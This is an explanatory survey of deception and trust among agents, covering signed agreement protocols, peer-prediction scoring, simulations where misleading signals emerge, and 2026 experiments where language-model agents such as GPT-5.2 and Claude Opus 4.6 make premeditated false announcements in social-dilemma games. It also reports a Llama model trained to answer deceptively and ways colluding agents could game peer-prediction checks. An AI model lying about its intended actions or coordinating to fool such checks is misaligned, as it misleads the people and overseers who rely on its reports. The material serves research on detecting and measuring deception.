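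Digital signatures remove the limit on how many liars the participants can tolerate. B can no longer falsely claim that an honest supplier said "sell", because it cannot forge the supplier's signature. If the supplier signs "recall" for A and "sell" for B, the warehouses exchange copies and find two conflicting instructions that only the supplier could have signed. Both then follow the agreed default. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures the honest participants can agree however many liars there are, provided they can reach one another without relying on liars to pass messages on.

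A signature stops a relay from altering a report, but it does not stop a witness from inventing one. If a carrier signs "batch undamaged" without opening a box, every warehouse receives the same false report and they all agree on it. Lamport and colleagues similarly note that a faulty radar can supply meaningless values, and that their protocol guarantees only that all the processors use the same ones. They recommend using several radars. Warehouses could likewise ask several witnesses and follow the majority, but they would need at least 2m + 1 witnesses to outvote m liars. Signed evidence from a third party can also be false if the third party didn't see what it vouches for.

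All these limits depend on the number of participants, so false names can defeat them. A group of four can cope with one liar, but if the liar registers three more names, four of the group's seven members are liars. The same arithmetic applies to language-model agents, which experimenters have also placed in groups with Byzantine players.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

An operator may want buyers to report whether the quality of each supplier's goods was good or bad when only the buyer sees the goods. Paying buyers whose reports match would reward them for saying what others are likely to say. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes peer prediction, which instead pays for a report according to how well it predicts another agent's report.

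In their example, adapted here to suppliers, half the suppliers are sound and half are poor. A buyer gets good goods 85% of the time from a sound supplier and 45% of the time from a poor one, or 65% overall. If one buyer got good goods, the supplier is more likely to be sound, so the probability that a second buyer also got good goods is

(0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.45²) / 0.65 = 0.71

If the first buyer got bad goods, the probability that the second buyer will report "good" is still 0.54. A payment for matching reports would therefore lead the first buyer to report "good" too.

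The operator instead uses the first report to forecast the second. The forecast probability that the second buyer will report "good" is 0.71 if the first buyer reported "good" and 0.54 if the first buyer reported "bad". The first buyer's payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second buyer's actual report. If the second buyer is honest, a first buyer with bad goods can expect the following payments.

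- For reporting "bad": 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
- For reporting "good": 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

An honest report earns a buyer more than a false one, including when the goods were good (−0.60 compared with −0.66), because a logarithmic payment is highest on average when the forecast matches what the buyer really believes. The operator can add a constant to make the payments positive.

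Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, but so is all buyers giving the same report every time. If all the other buyers always report "good", a buyer gets ln 0.71 = −0.34 for also reporting "good" and ln 0.54 = −0.62 for reporting "bad".

| What all buyers do | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | −0.63 |
| Always report "good" | −0.34 |
| Always report "bad" | −0.78 |

The best-paid equilibrium tells the operator nothing, and buyers can reach it without opening a single box.

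Multi-task versions weaken these equilibria by comparing reports on several suppliers. A simple version pays a buyer 1 if its report matches another buyer's report on the same supplier, and takes away 1 if their reports on two different suppliers match. Buyers who always report "good" match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Honest buyers match 62.5% of the time on the same supplier and 54.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.08 on average. Always reporting "good" is still an equilibrium, but it now pays less than honesty.

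Buyers can still beat this version if they coordinate on something that varies between suppliers but is unrelated to quality. For example, they could all report "good" when a supplier's registration number is even and "bad" when it is odd. Their reports would then always match on the same supplier but only half the time on different suppliers, so each buyer would earn 0.5.

### Peer prediction with language models

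Peer prediction for free text needs some way to judge how well one passage predicts another, which a language model can do. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to score models' answers to questions when no trusted answer key is available. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of another participant's answer, Aₜ, with and without seeing the answer being scored, Aₛ. The score is

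log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ)

The expert only has to estimate how much more likely one answer makes another, and doesn't need to know the right answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. If their priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts.

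Subtracting the second term solves the problem of identical reports if the expert knows what the participants are doing. In the supplier example, honest reports earn an average of 0.015. If everyone always reports "good" and the expert knows it, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0. But if the expert still assumes reports are honest, always reporting "good" earns ln(0.71/0.65) = 0.09, six times the average for honest reports.

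To test the method, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using the correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining worked less well when it used the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

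Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separated honest from deceptive answers. A model acting as judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. This matters because a market operator may have no model as capable as the agents it wants to check.

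However, the training experiment was a favourable case. Only one of the four copies of Llama that supplied the answers was instructed to deceive, so most of the answers had the truth in common. The proofs likewise cover a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues say collusion needs further research. Honest copies of one model could also cause problems if they share a mistaken belief, because their wrong answers would predict each other just as well as right ones.

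## Simulations of agents that learn their own signals

Freeborn's players learn to use signals that start out meaningless, but none of them has a reason to mislead. Other researchers have run similar simulations with agents whose interests conflict. The agents are usually neural networks that learn by reinforcement. They try actions, partly at random, and become more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. In most of these simulations, nobody programs the agents to lie or tells them what a signal means, so any deception has to come from the rewards.

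### Robots that compete for food

In 2007, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues bred robots to look for food in an arena. Each robot could switch on a light that the others could see. The researchers built each new generation by making random changes to the control programs of the robots that had done best. When the robots in a group were closely related and selection favoured whole groups, they evolved to guide one another to food with their lights. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved misleading signals, and their groups did worse overall. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes the misleading signals as deception that reduced competition for food by harming opponents.

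Two years later, Mitri and two of the same colleagues found that robots could also evolve to hide information. Early generations flashed at random, but they found the food and gathered around it, so the light was brightest there and guided their rivals. Later generations flashed less near the food but never stopped completely, because as the light revealed less, a robot gained less by flashing even less.

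Sarkadi and colleagues' definition requires an intention to deceive, which these robots could not have because they had no model of what other robots believed. Skyrms's test doesn't require intention, so it applies to them.

### Bargaining with meaningless symbols

Later researchers used neural networks and games that were more like markets. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents negotiated how to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew what the items were worth to itself but not to the other. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, neither got anything.

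Some pairs could see each other's proposals, which were binding. Others could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk, and had to accept or refuse proposals they could not see. "Selfish" agents earned the value of their own items, while "prosocial" agents each earned the combined value of both agents' items. The table gives each pair's average share of the highest joint reward it could have reached.

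| What the agents could exchange | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols and mostly repeated a single one. In prosocial pairs, the second agent used the symbols to describe what it valued, and the first used this to choose a division. A separate network given the messages recovered 81% of the second agent's item values, compared with 20% when given neither the messages nor the item pool. But prosocial pairs already scored 0.95 without messages, so communicating added only 0.04.

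Cao and colleagues took the results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues reran the selfish version in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) and explained the results differently. In their runs, when neither agent could communicate, the one that moved first took nearly everything, so it had nothing to gain from talking.

To test this, they replaced the symbols with a message that was easier to learn, in which each agent could reveal or mask each part of its actual proposal. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, and the first masked everything. The first agent could easily have learned to reveal its proposal, so its masking was probably a strategy and not a failure to learn.

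Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed how the game ended. An agent now had to repeat the other's latest proposal, which is hard to do without seeing it, instead of simply accepting. Both agents did badly in silence and earned more once they could exchange symbols. Selfish negotiators can therefore learn to use cheap talk if silence hurts both of them. However, even with the original researchers' help, Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce the original experiment's finding that adding symbols turned a lopsided division into a roughly even one on average.

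### Varying the conflict of interest

The same paper also contains a game in which the experimenter can set the degree of conflict. The sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, and the targets are b degrees apart. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol. The receiver, which sees neither target, picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

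If the symbol carries no information, each agent loses 90° on average. If the receiver picks a point between the two targets, the agents' losses add up to b. With b = 60°, each agent loses only 30° if the receiver picks the halfway point. With b = 180°, the losses add up to 180° whichever point the receiver picks, so one agent can do better only if the other does worse.

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained agents at seven values of b, from 0° to 180°. The agents' combined loss rose with b, and at 120° and above the symbols carried almost no information. This resembles Crawford and Sobel's result that a larger bias allows fewer distinct messages, but here the agents had to learn to communicate by trial and error. For each value of b, the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings, such as learning speed and vocabulary size, and reported the best, so the results show that selfish agents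 can learn to communicate but not how often they would.

When b was 120°, the agents could still have reduced their losses from 90° to 60° each if the receiver had chosen the point halfway between their targets. But a receiver that understands the sender perfectly does best by choosing its own target, which leaves the sender with a loss of b. Once b is more than 90°, a sender facing such a receiver does better by revealing nothing.

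Some senders revealed their targets anyway. When the sender could transmit a number instead of a symbol, the combined loss fell, but communication did not always help both agents. With b at 120° or 150°, the receiver came close to its own target, while the sender's loss was usually close to b, more than if it had stayed silent. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation because the receiver extracts information against the sender's interest. The manipulation depended on that design, and another version with numerical messages benefited both agents.

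Adding the two losses can't reveal this kind of exploitation. With b = 120°, losses of 60° each and losses of 0° and 120° both total 120°. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest squaring the losses before adding them, which gives 7,200 for the even split and 14,400 for the uneven one.

### Signals that nobody uses

An agent's signals can also reveal its plans without affecting other agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on games in which each chose an action from a small set. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, the agents exchanged symbols. One agent's symbol came to predict its next action, so it seemed to have learned to announce its plans.

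Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The symbols the agents sent were still about as closely related to their actions. In games where each agent had two actions, the score was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 without, on a measure where 0 means no connection. Usefulness cannot explain why the agents learned this link, since the other agent never received the real symbols.

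The link was a by-product of the network's design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its symbol, so the symbol carried information about the action. With separate networks for the two choices, the score fell to 0.028. In the original setup, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of the two-action games and more than 99% of the eight-action games. Each agent could already infer from the payoffs most of what it could learn from the other's symbol.

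Lowe and colleagues distinguish "positive signalling", in which messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from "positive listening", in which messages change what the receiver does. Deception requires both. If one of these agents had sent its usual symbol for action 1 and then chosen action 2, an observer might have called it a lie, but the other agent would have acted the same way whatever message it received. To show that agents have learned to deceive, researchers therefore need to change the message and check whether the receiver's behaviour changes too.

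### Learning to manage what others believe

Agents can also mislead through their actions. In Aitchison and colleagues' game, *Rescue the General*, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one green soldier tries only to cut down trees. Nobody can send messages, and blue soldiers can't see which team anyone else is on, so they have to judge the others by how they move and shoot.

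In half of the training runs, the researchers gave the red soldier a bonus for actions that would make others less likely to think it was red. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25% chance that a soldier is red. The soldier walks towards the trees, which a red soldier would do 10% of the time and the others 30% of the time. The observer's belief should change by a factor of

0.1 / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.4

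so the probability of red falls to 10%. The bonus is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, before scaling. An action that gave the soldier away would have a factor above 1 and earn a penalty. To calculate the bonus, the red agent has to estimate how its action looks from the other soldier's position, including what that soldier can see.

With the bonus, blue soldiers gave an average probability of 0.62 to each player's true role, compared with 0.71 without it. A blue soldier that knew only the number of players on each team would have averaged 0.66. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deception left the blue team worse informed than if it had seen nothing. But each condition had only four runs, and the margin of error on 0.62 was 0.08, so the evidence is weak.

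Deception also improved the red soldier's results only slightly, raising its average score from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale from −10 (a loss) to 10 (a win). Without the bonus, the red soldier did not learn to deceive, perhaps because deception helped little in this game or was too hard to discover. The green soldier, however, became more deceptive without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that once red soldiers imitated green ones, green soldiers had to avoid looking green to escape blue attacks.

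In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, Schulz, Alon and colleagues (2023) describe a buyer–seller game in which deception arose from ordinary rewards. The seller can infer the buyer's preferences from its purchases. Both agents have a theory of mind, so each models how the other reasons, and that model can include the other's model of it. A simple seller assumes that purchases reflect the buyer's true preferences. A buyer that models this seller can choose purchases that hide its preferences, and a seller that models such a buyer can learn to reinterpret or ignore the purchases.

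For example, suppose 70% of buyers in a small market value part A at 10 and part B at 6, and the rest value A at 6 and B at 10. Today each buyer takes one part of either kind at a price of 5. Tomorrow the seller will offer each buyer three units of part A at a unit price of its choosing. If the seller assumes that buyers took the part they prefer, it will charge 10 to those who took A and 6 to those who took B. A buyer who prefers A therefore gains 5 in total by taking A today, but 13 by taking B (1 today and 12 tomorrow).

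If all buyers who prefer A do this, everyone takes B, and the seller learns nothing from the choice. A seller who realises this will ignore the choice and charge everyone 10. Tomorrow's average income per buyer is then as follows:

| | Seller believes today's choice | Seller ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers choose what they like | 26.4 | 21 |
| Buyers hide what they like | 18 | 21 |

Being sceptical earns the seller an extra 3 if buyers are hiding their preferences but loses it 5.4 if they aren't. *Between prudence and paranoia*, by Alon, Schulz and colleagues, reports a similar loss in simulations. Agents that model others deeply can deceive successfully or be reasonably sceptical, but if their theory of mind is too sophisticated for the situation, they become paranoid and lose reward. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes a different defence, in which an agent looks for anomalies in the other's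 behaviour.

### An intermediary that rewrites messages

In the simulations described so far, messages and actions reached the other agent unchanged unless experimenters scrambled them to test for an effect. *Emergent Communication Under Misinformation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, puts a hostile intermediary between the sender and the receiver. The sender describes an object, and the intermediary alters the message to mislead the receiver. The altered message still has the general form of a genuine one. This is the broker's edit from the list of six ways to mislead, except that the sender and receiver are still inventing their language.

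The main finding is that the risk of such edits pushes agents towards compositional languages. Researchers usually measure how compositional a language is with topographic similarity, which tests whether similar objects get similar messages. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) defines it as the rank correlation between two sets of distances. The calculation has three steps:

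1. For each pair of objects, measure how different they are, for example by counting the attributes that differ.
2. For the same pair, count how many symbols have to change to turn one message into the other.
3. Rank the pairs by each of these distances and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) uses eight objects that are red or blue, round or square, and small or large, giving 28 pairs. Four supplier offers are enough to show how the score works.

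| Offer | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| high quality, in stock | aa | aa |
| high quality, out of stock | ab | ab |
| low quality, in stock | ba | bb |
| low quality, out of stock | bb | ba |

A receiver that knows either code can identify every offer. In code 1, the first letter always gives the quality and the second always gives the stock, so its topographic similarity is 1. In code 2, the second letter's meaning depends on the first. The offers "high quality, in stock" and "low quality, out of stock" have nothing in common, but their messages differ by only one letter. Code 2 has a topographic similarity of −0.5.

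Now suppose an intermediary can change one letter, and the buyer believes the message it receives. The table shows how many of the two fields the buyer gets wrong.

| Change to the message | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A random letter | 1 | 1.5 on average |
| The letter that does the most damage | 1 | 2 |

With code 1, no single change can spoil more than one field. Code 2 has weak points that random noise hits half the time and a deliberate attacker hits every time, so code 1's advantage is twice as large against the attacker. This agrees with the paper's finding that misinformation could produce more structured languages than random noise did. Earlier work had shown that noise encourages compositional languages. In the new simulations, languages that developed under misinformation were also better at describing unseen objects and easier for new agents to learn.

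The two-letter example depends on the buyer benefiting from each field it reads correctly. If the buyer earned nothing unless it read both fields correctly, any change would ruin the message in either code, and neither code would have an advantage.

An intermediary that doesn't adapt soon loses its effect. If it always changes the first letter, the buyer can learn to change it back. The buyer can then read both codes perfectly, so the pressure for a compositional language disappears. *Emergent Communication Under Misinformation* reports that agents can outmanoeuvre intermediaries, and that introducing new generations of intermediaries during training makes the pressure more consistent.

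Intermediaries that attacked only some of an object's attributes also made languages more compositional. The two codes suggest why. An intermediary that targets only quality would change the first letter. This leaves the stock field intact in code 1 but reverses it in code 2, so agents that use code 2 would lose information the intermediary wasn't trying to corrupt.

The sender and receiver in the simulations share the goal of communicating successfully, so the results do not show that a dishonest supplier would develop a compositional language. Such a supplier might prefer a language that is hard to check. Digital signatures would expose the intermediary's edits in either code, so the result is most relevant to unsigned messages, such as one agent's summary of another's report.

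Topographic similarity can also miss useful structure. Code 2 follows a simple rule: "a" as the second letter means that the offer is either good on both counts or bad on both. It scores −0.5 because only languages in which each part contributes separately score well. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) also discusses experiments in which agents coped well with new objects despite low compositionality scores, and sometimes did better with a non-compositional language than a compositional one.

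### Deciding from random subsets of messages

A receiver with several informants can protect itself in another way, by making sure that no small group of messages determines what it does. Sun and colleagues (2023) developed such a defence for agents that learn how to act on messages. The informants may each know something different, so the receiver can't simply adopt the most common message, as the warehouses did with the supplier's instruction. It takes a vote on actions instead:

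1. During training, the agent sees only a small random subset of its messages at a time, and learns to act on that.
2. In use, it draws many subsets of the same size from the messages it receives and works out an action from each.
3. It takes the action that the most subsets favour. If the action is a quantity, such as the size of an order, it takes the median.

Suppose a buyer receives 10 messages, of which at most 2 are false, and considers them in pairs. Of the 45 possible pairs, at least 28 contain only true messages and at most 17 contain a false one. If 18 or more pairs support an action, at least one of them must contain only true messages, whatever the false messages contain. If the buyer is choosing how much to order, the median of the orders based on each pair must lie between the smallest and largest orders based on true pairs, because more than half the pairs contain only true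 messages.

Larger subsets give each vote more information but are also more likely to include a false message.

| Messages in each subset | Number of subsets | Subsets with no false message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| 2 | 45 | 28 (62%) |
| 3 | 120 | 56 (47%) |
| 4 | 210 | 70 (33%) |

With subsets of three, false messages could affect more than half the votes, so the guarantee for quantities would fail. If three messages were false instead of two, even pairs would be too large, because only 21 of the 45 would contain no false message. When there are too many subsets to try, the agent can use a random sample of them, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

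The guarantee also ensures only that some set of true messages supports the action, not that the action is the best one. If the true pairs were split, with 14 supporting one supplier and 14 another, the 17 contaminated pairs could give a third supplier the most votes. The buyer would at least know that the guarantee did not apply, because the winning action had fewer than 18 votes.

A true message is harder to handle when only one informant can send it. If a single carrier saw that the warehouse had flooded, its warning would appear in only 9 of the 45 pairs. The other 36 would yield a recommendation to order as usual, which would win the vote. The method limits the influence of any small group, so it cannot distinguish a lone witness from a lone liar. It also assumes that the buyer can set a limit on the number of false messages, but a liar with several accounts can exceed that limit.

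### From toy worlds to real agents

All these simulations take place in very small worlds, where experimenters can change one thing and keep everything else the same. This control let Noukhovitch and colleagues trace the failure of negotiation to the rule for ending the game, and let Lowe and colleagues trace a false appearance of communication to shared network layers. They could not have found these causes by watching agents trade in an open market. The share of agents that learn to mislead is harder to generalize to other systems, because it depends on the payoffs, network designs and training settings that the experimenters chose.

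Simulated agents also differ from people in ways that affect their languages. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) notes that people use shorter expressions for common meanings, while simulated senders tend to make messages as long as allowed because longer messages are easier to tell apart. Larger human communities create more systematic languages, but larger populations of neural networks do so only if experimenters add other conditions, such as making the agents differ from one another or having each agent both send and receive.

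Agents can succeed without agreeing on what their signals mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to earn the maximum reward with about as few signals as possible, but their interpretations of the signals matched only about half the time. When a third agent joined, the group could not get back to its best performance. Such mismatches make lies hard to identify in a learned language, because a lie in Sobel's sense needs an accepted meaning, which many of these agents' signals did not have.

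Agents built on language models start with concepts of colour and shape, and with whatever they have absorbed about lying from human text. In *From Signals to Structure*, two such agents have 200 rounds to develop signals for red and blue shapes from symbols with no assigned meaning. The receiver has to pick the right object out of four. If agents like these started to mislead each other, an experimenter could not assume that they had learned to do so from the game's rewards.

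## Experiments with language models that announce their moves

Language models can play a game from a written description of its rules, without any training in it. Several experiments from 2026 use this ability to test whether agents do what they say they will. The researchers set the payoffs, ask each agent to announce its move before making it, and count how often the move differs from the announcement. The experiments with learned signals did not allow such a direct comparison, because the signals had no agreed meaning at the start.

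### A plan, an announcement and an action

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play the same game for ten rounds. Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their moves in turn, so later speakers see the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its action.

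The announcements are cheap talk. After each round, the agents see what everyone did and earned, and rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They see their own ratings again when they plan the next round.

An agent breaks its commitment if its action differs from its announcement. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the announcement also differed from the agent's private plan. For example, the break is premeditated if an agent plans to order an expensive dish, announces a cheap one and then orders the expensive one. If the agent plans and announces the cheap dish but then changes its mind, it has acted on impulse.

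The researchers used six games and three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. All five agents ran on the same model in 18 conditions, and one or two ran on a different model in another 108. Each of the 126 conditions was run 20 times, with five agents playing 10 rounds per run, for a total of 126,000 agent-rounds. For the same-model groups, the table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke and, in brackets, the percentage of those breaks that were premeditated.

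| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (diners split the bill equally) | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| El Farol (a bar is fun only if under half the group goes) | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons (a lake collapses if the group overfishes) | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (someone must volunteer to avoid a heavy loss) | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
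| Public Goods (a shared fund grows and is split equally) | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest Link (rewards depend on the lowest effort) | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (–) | 25.0 (75) |

The rates run from 0% for Claude in Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama in El Farol. The widest range for a single model is Llama's, from 10.1% to 98.6%. Shi and colleagues mistakenly attribute the full range to one model in their conclusion, but Llama's range is still wide enough to support their main point, that a model's honesty in one game is a poor predictor of its honesty in another.

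Across all same-model groups, agents had planned about 79% of the breaks. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where nearly all the breaks were impulsive.

The payoffs explain some of the variation. In Weakest Link, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If everyone announces the maximum and believes the others, nobody gains by doing less. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent that has promised to order the cheap dish always gains by ordering the expensive one. But in the Tragedy of the Commons, GPT-5.2 broke 74.2% of its announcements while Llama broke only 10.1%, and payoffs cannot explain that difference because both faced the same rules.

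Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan is itself model output and may not reflect the computation behind the action. In their design, each agent rereads its plan before it announces and again before it acts, so the plan may influence the action as well as predict it. The planning prompt also asks for the intended action and the announcement separately, which may suggest to the agent that the two could differ. Researchers could test the plan's influence by hiding it in the later stages, or by swapping in a different plan, and checking whether the action changes.

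### Breaking a promise and cooperating anyway

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, and the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2.

| Orders | Payoff from cheap dish | Payoff from expensive dish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cheap | 3.0 | – |
| 4 cheap, 1 expensive | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 cheap, 4 expensive | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 expensive | – | 2.0 |

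A diner who switches from the cheap meal to the expensive one gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only 6/5 = 1.2 more, so it gains 3.8 whatever the others order. Each of the other four also pays 1.2 more. If all five switch, each ends up with 2 instead of 3.

GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap dish and always ordered the expensive one, so they earned 2.00. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 on average, almost as much as five cooperating diners can. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents ordered a different dish from the one they announced about equally often (96.7% and 98.4% of the time), although only the Llama agents cooperated.

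The Llama agents are hard to call deceptive. An agent that announces the expensive dish and then orders the cheap one gives up 3.8 and saves each of the others 1.2. The sender loses and the receivers gain, so the announcement fails Skyrms's test. The receivers were probably not misled for long either, since Llama agents gave one another an average trust rating of 1.07, where 1 means the agent expects the other to lie or defect.

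The GPT-5.2 agents' promises look more like deception, but they had little effect. Even in the first round, before any agent had a track record, all five ordered the expensive dish, so no agent was fooled by another's promise. They earned exactly what they would have if they had said nothing and each ordered the dish that was best for itself.

The rate of broken announcements measures how often agents act differently from what they announced. To count deceptions, researchers would also need to know whether the receivers believed each announcement and whether its sender stood to gain if they did.

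### Changes over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues found four patterns in how often agents broke their announcements over time:

- Stable and high: GPT-5.2 stayed between 90% and 100% in the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama between 95% and 100% in El Farol.
- A rapid fall: Claude dropped from 100% to 6% after one round of the Diner's Dilemma, then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 fell from 97% to 5% in Public Goods.
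- A gradual fall: Llama went from 72% to 10% in Weakest Link, and Claude from 95% to 41% in the Tragedy of the Commons.
- A rise: GPT-5.2 went from 10% to 38% by the sixth round of the Volunteer's Dilemma and ended at 33%.

Agents that announced their moves more honestly did not always cooperate more. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents mostly stopped claiming that they would order the cheap dish, but they kept ordering the expensive one and earning about 2. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 agents became honest, but their payoffs stayed near 5, which is what everyone earns if nobody contributes. Claude agents in the same game became honest and also contributed more, and their payoffs rose from 5.00 to 6.07.

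### Groups that mix models

A single Llama agent did badly in the Diner's Dilemma when the other four agents ran on another model. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 per round among GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among Claude agents, who earned 2.62 each. When it announced last, after seeing all the other announcements, it earned even less, 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

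Shi and colleagues attribute the difference in behavior to how the models interpret announcements. In their view, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, so it orders the cheap dish when the others promise to do the same, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish anyway.

The gaps are clear, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so an expensive order always earns 5 more than a cheap order in the same round. The gap of 1.55 between Llama and GPT-5.2 therefore means only that Llama ordered the cheap dish 31 percentage points more often. Llama agents also ordered it when playing one another, although the others were announcing the expensive dish, so they may tend to order it whatever the others announce. The lone Llama agent's average trust in the GPT-5.2 agents was between 1.2 and 1.8 out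 of 5, which is low for an agent that supposedly treats their announcements as binding.

The result also reversed when the group contained two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents. The Llama agents then earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53. A fixed difference in how the models interpret announcements cannot explain both results.

An agent can earn much more than others without exploiting them. In the El Farol game, agents who go to the bar earn 10 each if fewer than half the group goes and lose 5 each otherwise, while those who stay home earn 0. Llama agents playing one another almost always announced that they would go and then stayed home, earning an average of 0.01. When a lone Claude agent joined four Llama agents and announced first, it earned 7.40 and they earned 0.04, no less than they earned among themselves.

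When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, they all ordered the expensive dish and earned about 2. Shi and colleagues report that these agents stopped making false promises by the fourth round and that trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. False promises cannot have stopped that early in every mixed group. When one Claude agent played four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, deception rates over the whole game were 44% for Claude and 66% for GPT-5.2, too high for agents that were honest from the fourth round on. Where trust rose, it was because the agents accurately announced that they would not cooperate.

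### Advisers with a known bias

An agent's announcement is about its own next move, but a supplier's agent also has to report facts. *Truthful AI Advisors* tests eight models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. In this game, t is the true number and b is the sender's bias, and a larger bias allows fewer useful messages.

The benchmark measures honesty by how much a receiver could learn from the messages. It divides the range into 20 equal bins and compares the true bin, r, with the bin that a receiver would infer from the message, c:

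I = Σ p(r, c) ln [p(r, c) / (p(r) p(c))]

Dividing I by its value for a receiver with perfect knowledge gives a score from 0 (the messages carry no information) to 1 (they always identify the right bin). The models' scores below exclude Llama 3.3, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias b | Most messages in theory | Highest score in theory | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
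| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models stated the true number plus their bias, which revealed far more than the theory allows in equilibrium. If the buyer needed 0.40 and the bias was 0.12, a model would typically report 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

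These reports score as highly honest because a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover t. But under Sobel's definition, a report of 0.52 when the truth is 0.40 is a lie. A buyer that took it at face value would order 0.52, which is the supplier's ideal order. The score therefore measures how informative the messages are to a receiver that can interpret them, and is a poor measure of whether they are true.

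The researchers fitted the benchmark's receiver to the models' own messages, so it could decode them. With such a receiver, a sender that adds the bias loses no more than one that reveals t exactly, and less than one that sends the vague equilibrium messages. The models therefore had no reason to be vague, and the results do not show what they would do if vagueness benefited them.

Some of the models could produce the vague messages when told how many intervals the equilibrium had. With this hint, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. To check whether the models were working out the answer, the researchers also gave them a number that was too high for any equilibrium to exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other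 models did so at most 2% of the time, so there is little evidence that they were doing more than following the hint.

An error in the original scoring program nearly hid the reasoning models' ability. The program used the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "[0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven intervals in 80% of its messages at a bias of 0.01, but its score was 0.17. Its score rose to 0.54 with a program that distinguished the formats. A buyer's agent could make the same mistake by reading a field's value without checking what kind of value it is.

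### Threats, bluffs and broken promises of peace

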